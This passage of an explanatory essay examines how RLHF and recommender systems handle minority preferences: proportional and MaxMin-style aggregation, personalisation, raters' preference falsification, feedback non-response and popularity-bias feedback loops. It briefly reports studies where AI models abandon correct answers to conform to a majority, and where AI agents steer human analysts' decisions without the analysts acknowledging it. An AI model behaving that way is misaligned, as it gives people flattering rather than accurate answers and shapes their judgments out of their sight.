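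A rule that adjusts voters' influence as it builds a ranking can avoid this limit. Proportional Sequential Borda ranks the option with the highest Borda score first, then reduces the influence of the groups that supported it, so the other groups count for more in choosing the next option. However, nobody can state in advance what weights the rule will use.

Baharav and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of real preferences, about self-driving cars, kidney transplants and food deliveries, and treated every participant as a separate group. In the table, 1 means that the worst-treated person agreed with exactly their share of the rankings, and a lower number means less than their share.

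| Data | People | Original data: ordinary mean | Original data: angular mean | Two features: ordinary mean | Two features: angular mean | Two features: Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food deliveries | 19 | 11 | 11 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Kidney transplants | 404 | 134 | 135 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 76 |
| Self-driving cars | 137 | 111 | 111 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 30 |

On the original data, the choice of method hardly mattered, because people's preferences were fairly similar. To create more conflict, the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most. The ordinary mean then fell below 1 on two of the three sets, while the angular mean stayed above 1 on all of them.

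A score of 3.3 represents little agreement for one person among 404, who is entitled to agree with only 0.25% of the rankings. It means agreement about 0.8% of the time, so the proportional rule still overrode that person in more than 99% of comparisons. Proportionality protects a large group with common preferences but gives almost no protection to someone whose views are unique.

The angular mean doesn't prevent exaggeration either. If the two groups' true vectors are at right angles, a 60% majority can move the mean to its own true vector by reporting one 60 degrees further from the minority's, since 0.6 × 60 = 0.4 × 90. Developers would also need to know each person's weights, which they can't get from anonymous comparisons. For now, the angular mean is better suited to systems with a few agreed features, such as kidney allocation, than to chatbots.

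### Serving the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply a different idea of fairness to language models: they train the model to do as well as possible for whichever group is least satisfied.

The method first sorts raters into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds. Each round finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

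Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on the choices of two groups of raters with different tastes, both simulated with GPT-4. When the groups were equally large, the model correctly predicted their choices 67% and 70% of the time. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. They also proved that the harm to a group has a lower limit, which rises as the group's share of the raters falls and its tastes become more distinctive.

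MaxMin-RLHF did better in one test, where GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's 57.5% of the time when judging by one group's tastes and 60% by the other's. A model trained with a single reward on ten-to-one data scored 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority. But the MaxMin model appears to have learned from equal groups, so the fairer comparison is with a single-reward model also trained on equal groups, which scored 56% and 52%. MaxMin-RLHF beat that model by 1.5 points for the first group and 8 for the second, on only 50 prompts.

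In another experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two groups' wishes were compatible, so satisfying the majority did not require ignoring the minority.

When groups want different things, doing the best for the worst-off group can give a small minority far more than its share. Suppose that 99% of users want plain answers, 1% want tactful ones, and each user values the preferred kind at 1 and the other at 0. Always giving plain answers leaves the 1% with nothing. The worst-off group does best when half the answers are plain and half are tactful, whatever the sizes of the groups. A proportional rule would give tactful answers 1% of the time.

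It is also hard to tell who is worst off. Comparisons reveal only the difference between two rewards, so adding ten to every reward in one group changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group has the lowest average. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) points this out and adds an assumption about the form of the rewards. The assumption makes groups mathematically comparable, but it can't establish that a reward of 2 means the same satisfaction to different people.

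Mukherjee and colleagues also found that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when it has little data from the minority. In a repeat of the film-review experiment, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. The method learns each group's reward separately, so its estimate for a small group is unreliable, and training then pushes the language model strongly toward preferences that the group may not have.

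An alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns from all raters which features of an answer matter to people, and uses each group's data only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. The table shows the answers' average score by the minority's standards. With perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences, the scores would have been 0.81 for film reviews and 0.41 for maths.

| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews: MaxMin | Film reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
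|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep-RLHF helped most when the minority was small. On the maths task, MaxMin-RLHF was better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, perhaps because the group then had enough data of its own and borrowing from the majority made its distinctive preferences harder to learn. In both tasks the groups had something in common, such as wanting correct answers, so a minority that shares little with everyone else would gain less from SharedRep-RLHF.

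### Separate models and personal ones

If groups want different things, a developer can also model each group's preferences separately instead of looking for one compromise. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, sorted 60 simulated raters into three clusters and gave each cluster its own reward model. One group liked concise answers, another detailed ones and the third technical ones. Accuracy in predicting the raters' choices rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

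The paper calls one group the majority, but all three had 20 members, so the experiment is weak evidence about small minorities. It does show that a single reward can serve people badly even when the groups are the same size. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on their reward models. A developer who did would still have to work out which reward model suits a new user.

Personalisation goes further by treating every user as a group of one. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who doesn't exist. A developer could store a compact description of each user's tastes, train a small add-on to the model for each person, or put notes about the user into the prompt. Notes are easy to add and can change an answer's style, but Gârbacea thinks they have less effect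 on how a model reasons. She reports that personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15–30% on a benchmark built to test personalisation.

This is the most complete remedy for everyday disagreements, such as whether advice should be plain or tactful. The children in Guinier's example had to play one game at a time, but a chatbot can give each user the kind of advice they prefer.

Gârbacea says personalisation helps minorities without making the majority worse off, but this is true only when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. If a user wants help harassing a neighbour, the answer affects the neighbour too. Personalisation can also harm the user, since a model that learns to agree with someone may shield them from other views or keep them holding opinions they would otherwise have outgrown. Gârbacea therefore recommends bounded personalisation, in which everyone gets the same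 safety rules and individual tastes apply within them.

Personalisation also leaves the default in place. New users get the behaviour that pooled ratings produced until the system learns something about them, and people who rarely use a chatbot or keep its memory off may never get anything else.

### Who defines the groups

The remedies differ in who decides what counts as a group. When officials draw a district for Black voters, they decide in advance that race is what its residents have in common. Proportional elections leave this decision to the voters, and Graber (1996), in *Conflicting Representations*, defends Guinier on the grounds that people can then choose their own political identities. Under cumulative voting, a Black farmer can vote as a Black resident one year and as a farmer the next.

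Raters don't choose their group under MaxMin-RLHF. An algorithm assigns them to groups based on their past clicks, and the developer sets the number of groups. If there are only two, a small religious minority may be grouped with people who merely like short answers. The method would then protect the group's average member, and the religious minority could still lose every time. Using more groups would help, but each would have less data, and MaxMin-RLHF is weakest when groups have little data.

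The angular mean needs each person's weights but no list of groups. However, the developer chooses which features people can give weight to. If the developer leaves out religion, people who care about it can't win any cases on that basis, however fair the averaging is. Personalisation lets users speak for themselves if they state their preferences, but much less if the system infers them from age, language or behaviour.

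### Whether a preference deserves to win

All these methods take preferences as given. Suppose that 40% of people want self-driving cars to sacrifice foreigners to save citizens. A proportional rule would let them prevail in about 40% of the disputed cases. MaxMin-RLHF could favor them even more, because it trains the model to please the least satisfied group, which may well be the group that hates fair treatment of foreigners.

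Graber finds the same difficulty in Guinier's politics. Madison wanted institutions to reduce the influence of every prejudice, and wouldn't have been content with a system that represented all prejudices equally. Guinier's cumulative voting is open to this objection, but less so than the AI methods. A prejudiced minority that wins two of five seats still has to argue for its policy in public and find a third vote. An AI rule that guarantees the minority a share of decisions requires neither.

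It seems better, then, to limit what any group can win before dividing up the rest. A developer could exclude answers that violate other people's rights, and use proportional or personalised methods for matters such as tone, emphasis and religious custom. This is roughly the proposal known as bounded personalisation. The limits have to be the same for everyone, so a minority that disagrees with them can't get a turn at setting them and can only try to persuade whoever does.

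## Do people say what they think when they give feedback?

People often hide what they think when saying it could lose them friends, standing or pay. Raters have little to fear from one another, since they usually work alone and never meet. But the company that pays them may grade their answers, which gives them a reason to guess what it wants. Good evidence shows that people hide their views from those around them, though the average effect in surveys is small. There is much less evidence that raters hide theirs from an employer.

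### Tocqueville on the shunned dissenter

In a footnote to his chapter on the majority's unlimited power in *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville describes asking a man in Pennsylvania why he had seen no Black voters at the polls, although the law let them vote. The man answered that they were afraid of being attacked, and that the magistrates couldn't protect them against the majority's prejudice. Even an accurate count of the ballots would have missed the views of the Black voters who stayed away.

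Tocqueville thought the majority in America had more power over thought than any European king. A king can punish people for what they do, but forbidden ideas still circulate in secret, even at court. In America, he wrote, people argue until the majority has made up its mind, and then both sides fall silent. Someone who keeps arguing stays out of prison and keeps his property and civil rights, but nobody will elect him or be seen with him. Tocqueville imagines the majority telling him, "You are free to think differently from me", and adding that he is now a stranger among his own people.

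The people who secretly agree with the dissenter matter most in this account. Before publishing his opinions, he thinks that many others share them. They do, but they desert him for fear of being shunned too, and in the end he gives in. Censorship then becomes unnecessary. Tocqueville claimed that the Inquisition never stopped anti-religious books from circulating in Spain, while the American majority had removed even the wish to publish them.

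Tocqueville's evidence was anecdotal, and his claim that he knew of no country with less freedom of discussion than America is hard to believe. But two modern theories make his idea that sympathisers stay silent testable.

### The spiral of silence

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster, published the theory of the spiral of silence in 1974. It assumes that most people fear isolation and use conversation and the news to keep rough track of which opinions are gaining ground. They speak up less when they think their side is losing and more when they think it is winning. Everyone then hears the winning side more often than its numbers justify, which makes the losing side even more reluctant to speak.

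Suppose 55 people in a town of 100 favour a new road and 45 oppose it. If all the supporters talk about it but only 15 of the opponents do, opponents make up 15 of the 70 voices, so a minority of 45% looks like one of 21%. The theory allows for a hard core who speak regardless, and it implies that a majority can fall silent if its members wrongly believe they are outnumbered.

To measure people's willingness to speak, Noelle-Neumann asked whether they would discuss a controversial subject with a stranger who brought it up on a five-hour train journey. Many later studies have used similar questions.

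### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* for publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private preference. In his account, people weigh three things when they choose what to say: their private belief about which outcome would be better, the rewards and punishments that others attach to an opinion (reputation), and the relief of not having to pretend (self-expression). In a large group, private belief counts for little because one voice rarely changes the result, so the choice depends mainly on the other two.

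Suppose that ten workers all privately dislike a new timetable. A worker who objects loses one point of reputation for every colleague who still appears to support it. The relief of being honest is worth 9, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points to the ten workers, and each objects as soon as the relief is at least as large as the loss. The first worker objects immediately, since nine colleagues appear to support the timetable and the loss is 9 points. Each of the others would now lose 8 points by objecting, which is more than the relief is worth to any of them, so nobody joins in and the manager sees nine workers in favour and one against.

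Suppose one of the two workers who value honesty at 7 has a bad morning and values it at 8 instead. This worker objects, which lowers the penalty for objecting to 7 for the rest. The other worker at 7 then objects, the penalty drops to 6, and so on until all ten have objected. Apparent support for the timetable falls from 90% to zero, although nobody's opinion of it has changed.

Kuran used this model to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part. Nobody can observe the thresholds in advance, so the model is more useful for explaining surprises than for predicting them. It is broader than Noelle-Neumann's theory because it covers people who may keep quiet for fear of losing a job as well as those who fear losing friends.

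### How much people conform

In experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch reported in the 1950s, a student sat in a small group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students repeated the wrong answer about 37% of the time in those rounds, though about a quarter never did. People judging the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

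Two variations are more informative than the headline figure. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, conformity fell by about three quarters, which fits Tocqueville's view that the silence of sympathisers does much of the damage. When the student could write the answer down privately, it fell by about two thirds. The rest presumably came from students who had begun to doubt their own eyes, and they weren't falsifying anything. (AI models have a similar weakness. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that models which did well on a simple visual test alone gave wrong answers under pressure from a majority.)

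Surveys on real controversies find much weaker effects. In 1997 Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan combined 17 studies of the spiral of silence, with more than 9,500 respondents, and found a correlation of only 0.05 between thinking that others agree with you and being willing to speak. In 2018 Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined 66 studies, with more than 27,000 participants, and found a correlation of 0.10. If half of people felt supported and half of people spoke up, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that 55% of those who felt supported spoke up, compared with 45% of the rest.

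The correlation varied a good deal around that average. In the 2018 analysis it reached 0.34, or 67% against 33% in the same picture, when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives. Many of the studies asked what people would do in an imaginary conversation. A spiral is also supposed to build over time, so a survey taken at one moment could miss it. Still, these results don't support the idea that most people with unpopular opinions are too frightened to mention them.

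Small effects on speech may matter more when people misjudge what others think. In a study published in 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same neighbourhoods, and privately asked each man whether women should be free to work outside the home. Although 87% said yes, about three quarters underestimated how many of the others in the room agreed.

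The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group, and let every man choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who learned the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The difference in how many had started work was too small to be conclusive. Here the men who stayed silent were the majority, and they had been deferring to a norm that most of them rejected.

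### What replaces the crowd when raters work alone

A rater comparing two answers on a screen at home is more like the students in Asch's experiments who wrote their answers down than those who spoke aloud. The rater can't see other people's votes and won't meet the people who cast them, so the classical mechanism, social pressure from the majority, should be weak. But Kuran's broader version, in which any reward or punishment can distort what people say, applies whenever someone checks the rater's choices.

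A company can create this pressure through pay. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) describes two bonus schemes for crowd workers. One rewards matching a randomly chosen colleague, and the other rewards matching the majority of the others. Suppose the bonus is 10 cents and a rater prefers the tactful answer but expects 70% of the others to pick the plain one. Under the first scheme, an honest vote earns 3 cents on average and a vote for the plain answer earns 7. Under the second, with nine other raters, an honest vote earns about 1 cent and a vote for the plain answer about 9, because the majority of the nine will pick the plain answer 90% of the time. If some raters give in, the others will learn from their payments that the plain answer is even more popular than they thought, which could set off a spiral even if the raters never speak to one another.

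Della Penna and Reid (2012) proved a general result of this kind in *Crowd & Prejudice*. In their example, teaching assistants mark the same exams separately and expect a reward for agreeing. If each believes that the others favour neat handwriting, even those who know the subject do best by favouring it too. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) cites a related scheme in which workers who always answer "good" earn more than honest ones. According to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), bonuses for matching answers at best bring out the part of the answer that workers commonly understand, so they are least suited to finding out what a minority knows.

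None of these papers shows that AI companies pay chatbot raters for matching one another. There is better evidence that companies check raters' labels against the designers' own, as in the screening of InstructGPT's contractors. Such a check rewards agreement with the company, whatever the other raters think, so the conformity it produces needn't favour the majority. Removing raters who diverge too often takes their votes out of the data and warns the others not to diverge.

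The wording of the question can have a similar effect without any threat. Coyne gives the example of asking whether "most people" would find an answer offensive. This is sensible if a developer wants to know about community standards, but raters have to set their own views aside, and their answers are only accurate if they can judge what others think. If the men in Riyadh had rated an answer in favour of women working, many would have approved of it but might have reported that most people wouldn't.

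Developers can avoid much of this. Coyne notes that for its 2022 dataset, Anthropic didn't filter workers by agreement and banned only a few for very poor work. It mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, although it discussed hard cases with them in a shared chat channel. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues told raters to follow their own opinion instead of an outside standard. The vendor paid them a preset rate of $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

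### Do raters actually adjust their answers?

The clearest accounts come from workers who labelled other kinds of data. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada interviewed 55 people, most of them data workers in Venezuela and Argentina, and read 210 sets of task instructions. One set began with "We value your individual opinion" and ended with a warning that anyone who gave low-quality responses would be banned and not paid. At the Argentine company in the study, managers encouraged workers to think about what the client might want.

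A Venezuelan worker called Gonzalo described labelling hateful posts for a client. He said the client wouldn't count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but a Latino would read it differently. If he applied his own reading, the client would mark his work as wrong. Giving the client's answer was preference falsification in the strict sense if he presented it as his own judgment, but not if he understood the job as applying the client's definition. In either case, the developer harms the minority by later treating the label as the workers' opinion.

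*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) calls this behaviour "performative alignment". It reviews 346 papers on data labelling and concludes that the threat of non-payment makes workers in poorer countries suppress their own views and guess at the client's. But it cites only three works for this claim, one of them Miceli and Posada's, so the evidence is weaker than the size of the review suggests.

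Workers who rate chatbots report fear and insecurity. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a newspaper report on people who rate Google's AI, one of whom asked for anonymity for fear of professional reprisal. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation standards, time pressure and loss of access to work among the problems US data workers face. These conditions give workers a motive to conform, but don't prove that they do.

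Experiments suggest that deference to AI may be as important as deference to an employer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked labels suggested by an AI had a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected. Offering extra pay to the best performers made no meaningful difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that money easily changes people's answers, though the task had right answers, so the result may not apply to matters of opinion.

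Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, found a much stronger effect among 50 professional data analysts. Each worked with an AI agent that argued for one of two defensible choices, picked by coin flip. The analysts followed the agent 86% of the time, but only 15% mentioned it when explaining their decisions. This suggests that raters' own accounts of whether they were influenced may be unreliable, though these analysts weren't rating chatbots.

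A direct test would ask the same chatbot raters for their opinions twice, once under the usual checks and once in a way the company could not trace. None of these studies did that. The claim that commercial raters hide minority views is therefore still a conjecture, and nobody knows how often it happens.

### Raters who have no view to hide

A simpler explanation for some unreliable ratings is that the rater had no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in the PRISM dataset where one person had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In about 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and it seems unlikely that this person was concealing a controversial opinion.

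Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 inconsistent scores for identical exchanges. They judged that 57% reflected no real preference and 32% reflected a preference formed on the spot, such as a view on whether a neutral reply about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent cases, and the classification took some judgment.

Random votes make a majority look smaller than it is, while conformity makes it look larger. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a careless rater as one who picks at random. Suppose 60% of raters prefer plain answers and 40% prefer tactful ones. If a fifth of the votes are random, the recorded split is 58/42. If half of the minority votes with the majority instead, the split is 80/20. The gap between the two rewards, which would be 0.405 with honest votes, falls to 0.32 in the first case and rises to 1.39 in the second. Real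 carelessness may be less random. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and can raise agreement for the wrong reasons, for example if everyone in a hurry picks the longer answer.

Removing inconsistent raters to deal with careless ratings can also change the majority's verdict. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests, though they don't claim that the new verdicts are better for training. Consistency checks also can't detect preference falsification, since a rater who always gives the company's answer will look perfectly consistent.

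### People who give no feedback at all

Feedback leaves out the opinions of people who quit or never respond. There is almost no evidence on why chatbot raters leave, or whether those who leave think differently. Such evidence would be worth collecting, because uneven departures can shrink a minority's share of the pool even if nobody falsifies an answer. Suppose a pool starts with 60 raters of one kind and 40 of another, and each month 10% of the first kind leave but 20% of the second do, perhaps because the checks keep marking them wrong. After six months, about 32 of the first kind and 10 of the second remain, so the minority's share has dropped from 40% to 25%.

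Feedback buttons miss even more of what people think. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that software developers using a chat assistant clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) cautions that Claude's users may click mainly when an answer is notably good or bad. If so, the clicks would rarely record mild dissatisfaction.

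With so few responses, the ratings are very weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. Suppose that users rate 2% of conversations and approve of 70% of those. The true approval rate would be 99.4% if everyone who didn't respond was satisfied and 1.4% if none of them was. It is surely somewhere in between, but estimating it requires an assumption about the people who didn't respond.

The design of feedback tools may discourage some people more than others. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) studied feedback tools with eBay's users and staff, and found that the tools often didn't explain what users would gain from responding. Wording such as "provide helpful feedback" can also suggest that only some feedback is welcome. People who expect to be in the minority might well hold back as a result, although the study didn't test whether they respond less.

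### Why no voting rule can recover an unreported view

Suppose that a developer's records show 80 votes for plain answers and 20 for tactful ones. Perhaps 20 people prefer tact and all of them said so. Perhaps 40 do and half of them kept it to themselves. In general,

recorded share = true share × proportion of the group that reports its view

and a recorded share of 20% fits 20% × 1, 40% × 0.5 and even 100% × 0.2. Any rule for combining votes works from the records alone. Since the records are identical in all three cases, the rule must give the same result in all three, and it can't be right about the true share in each.

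This holds for the Borda and Copeland rules, and also for methods meant to protect minorities. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, groups people by their recorded choices, so it would put silent dissenters in the majority's group and treat them as part of the majority. Della Penna and Reid's proof has the same structure. They compare a crowd that honestly reports the truth with one that reports a shared prejudice, and suppose that both give identical answers. No method can then accept the first crowd's answers and reject the second's.

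Solving this problem requires outside information. Della Penna and Reid showed that a few trusted labels are enough for factual questions, because workers who report the prejudice will contradict those labels. Questions of taste have no such labels, and if the company wrote some, raters would again have a reason to copy the company.

### What anonymous and indirect questions can do

The extra information can come from asking at least some people in a way that makes it safe to be honest. Raters are already anonymous to one another, but it would help if they were also anonymous to whoever pays and grades them. This conflicts with an earlier section's advice to keep each rater's choices together, which developers need to do to detect groups with different preferences. As a compromise, an outside body could pay the raters and hold their names, while the developer sees only a code for each person.

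Other techniques protect people even if their names are known. In *randomised response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, chance hides each person's answer. In one version, a rater secretly tosses a coin before saying whether an answer is offensive. On heads the rater says yes regardless, and on tails the rater answers honestly. Nobody can tell what a particular yes means, but the total is still informative:

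share saying yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × true share

If 60% say yes, the true share is 20%. But in this example the developer needs six times as many raters to estimate the share as accurately as with honest direct answers.

A *list experiment* estimates how many people hold a sensitive opinion without asking any of them to admit it. Half the participants see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement. Bursztyn and colleagues used this method to check whether Saudi men had merely told interviewers what they wanted to hear, and again found a large majority in favour of women working.

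Both methods estimate how many people in a group hold a view, so they can't supply an honest label for each of the thousands of answer pairs that a reward model learns from. A developer could use them to check a few sensitive subjects, and collect ratings differently wherever protected answers differ from ordinary ones.

Ordinary comparisons may already partly protect raters from pressure to hide their views. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) explains that researchers can reduce pressure to give the respectable answer by asking people to judge invented cases whose details vary, instead of asking directly about a social group. Similarly, a rater comparing two long answers can choose the more religious one without saying anything about religion, and could say that it was better written. That protection weakens if the company asks for a written reason or scores raters on whether their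 choices match its own.

Developers can't solve this problem by replacing people with AI models. In the same study, models trained to follow instructions judged marginalised groups more favourably than human respondents did, even when the questions were indirect. A simulated panel would therefore tend to give the socially acceptable answers that indirect questions are designed to avoid.

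## How can minority tastes and views disappear without being voted down?

A minority taste can disappear when a system learns what to show people from their earlier choices, because people could choose only from what the system had already shown them. Nobody has to vote against the taste or hide it. Recommender systems, which select the films, songs and posts people see online, had this problem long before chatbots did, and researchers have studied it there in more detail.

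### Popularity bias and its loop

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering: they find people whose past choices resemble a user's and suggest what those people liked. These systems have far more evidence about hits than about anything else. *Popularity bias* is their tendency to show popular items more than the items' popularity among users warrants. Recommending a hit frequently is not a bias in itself, since many people want it.

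Suppose a site has two films that visitors like equally, so one in ten people who see either film on the front page clicks on it. By luck, film A has 60 clicks and film B has 40. If the site always features the film with more clicks, the next 1,000 visitors add 100 clicks to A and none to B, and B's share of the clicks falls from 40% to 20%. After 10,000 visitors, it is below 4%. A model that learns from these clicks will rate A much higher than B, even though visitors like them equally.

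The result depends on how strongly the site favours the leader. If it featured each film in proportion to its clicks, B's share would on average stay at 40%, though luck could move it either way. B gradually disappears because the site gives the leader a larger share of the front page than its share of clicks.

The feedback loop in a recommender system can affect users as well as items. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), disadvantaged groups of users get progressively worse recommendations as the system learns from its own output.

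### The music-market experiment

A real market has only one history, so it is hard to tell how much a hit's success depends on an early lead. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), got around this by creating several histories. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and let them listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants in their own "world" had downloaded each song. There were eight of these worlds, which began from the same starting point and developed separately.

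In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose without seeing the counts. The hits also differed from world to world. Songs that did best without the counts seldom did badly, and those that did worst seldom became hits, but results for the rest varied widely.

A second version of the experiment listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, and both effects grew stronger. This version is closer to a recommender because popularity also determined what people saw first, but it can't separate the effect of a song's position from that of its download count. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and many more songs.

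In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up with 12,207 participants, researchers inverted the songs' popularity counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall.

So an early lead matters most for songs of middling appeal. A song that a few people love and everyone else ignores would look middling in the download totals. The experiments counted downloads but didn't test whether people with unusual tastes found what they wanted.

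### How people with niche tastes fare

Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, examined this using about a million film ratings from 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. They counted the top 20% of films as popular. Their "niche" group was the fifth of users who had rated the lowest share of popular films, and less popular films made up more than half of what this group had rated. For the fifth with the highest share, popular films made up more than 85%.

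The researchers then had several algorithms recommend ten films to each user. A user who has rated 70 popular films and 30 others might expect a similar mix, but many of the lists were almost entirely popular films. Except when the recommendations were random, every group got more popular films than its own ratings suggested, and the gap was largest for niche users. One algorithm, SVD++, came closer to users' own mix than the others.

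Part of the difference between groups arises because the study measured the percentage rise in the average popularity of each group's films. Suppose everyone gets the same list, and on average 30% of users have rated each film on it. That is a 200% rise for someone whose own films average 10%, but only a 20% rise for someone whose films average 25%. But the share of popular films in the lists also shifted most for niche users.

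Niche users had rated more films than anyone else, so a lack of data about them can't explain the result. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) found that no group's recommendations matched its interests well, not even those for blockbuster fans, but the mismatch was far worse for the niche group. The 2019 study didn't check whether popular recommendations were still good ones. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) did, and found that most algorithms were less accurate for readers with niche or varied tastes.

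Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated how the mismatch grows. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm recommended films to the MovieLens users, the simulated users accepted some of them, and the algorithm learned from the enlarged records. If the recommended films are more popular than the recorded ones by an amount θ, each round raises the average popularity of the records:

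new average = old average + K × θ / (N + K)

N is the number of ratings already recorded, and K is the number of recommendations that users accept. If 1,000 recorded ratings average 20% and users accept 100 recommendations averaging 30%, the average rises to 20.9%, and the next round starts from that average.

All three algorithms recommended a shrinking range of increasingly popular films. Women made up 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings, so the original average for all users mostly reflected men's choices. Women's records moved towards that average and changed more than men's did. By the end, the two groups' tastes were almost indistinguishable in the system's data.

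The simulated users accepted films according to each film's position in the list, so their records were bound to drift towards whatever the algorithm put first. Real people can ignore a suggestion. Mansoury and colleagues also point out that the simulation changed only the system's record of people's tastes, not the tastes themselves. As it ran, the system had less and less evidence of what the women in the data liked.

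### Corrections and what they cost

A developer can correct for exposure by giving a click more weight if the system rarely showed the item. Suppose 1,000 people see one song and 50 click on it, while 20 people see another and 2 click. The first song has far more clicks, but the second has a higher click rate, 10% against 5%. But those two clicks may be luck, and the correction would give them extra weight anyway. Showing the second song to more people would test whether its higher rate was luck, but it might bore some of them.

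Some developers instead give certain users' data more weight. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) gives the most weight to people who use a service heavily and prefer obscure items. Their data was especially useful for improving recommendations to mainstream users too, so helping a minority doesn't always make recommendations worse for the majority.

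Re-ranking adjusts a trained model's scores without changing the model. A simple version divides each score by 1 + α × popularity. If a hit film scores 1.0 with a popularity of 1, and an obscure film scores 0.8 with a popularity of 0.1, setting α to 0.5 lowers their scores to 0.67 and 0.76, and the obscure film moves ahead. The same correction applies to everyone, including people who wanted the hit.

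A calibrated list contains the same share of popular items as the user's past choices. If 70% of those choices were popular, seven out of ten recommendations are too. The drawback is that the other three must be less popular items, even if the system can't predict well which ones the person would like.

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Amazon Music, compared uniform corrections with individual ones. The study's own method estimates whether a user's recommendations are more or less popular than the user's past choices, then shifts the model's internal calculations in the opposite direction. A uniform version pushes everyone towards less popular items. The table shows the mismatch between recommendations and past choices, where 0 is a perfect match, at the strongest setting that reduced accuracy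 by no more than 10%.

| Data | No correction | Individual correction | Uniform correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places visited in Tokyo | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.509 |
| Films, smaller set | 0.211 | 0.176 | 0.434 |
| Films, larger set | 0.418 | 0.382 | 0.378 |

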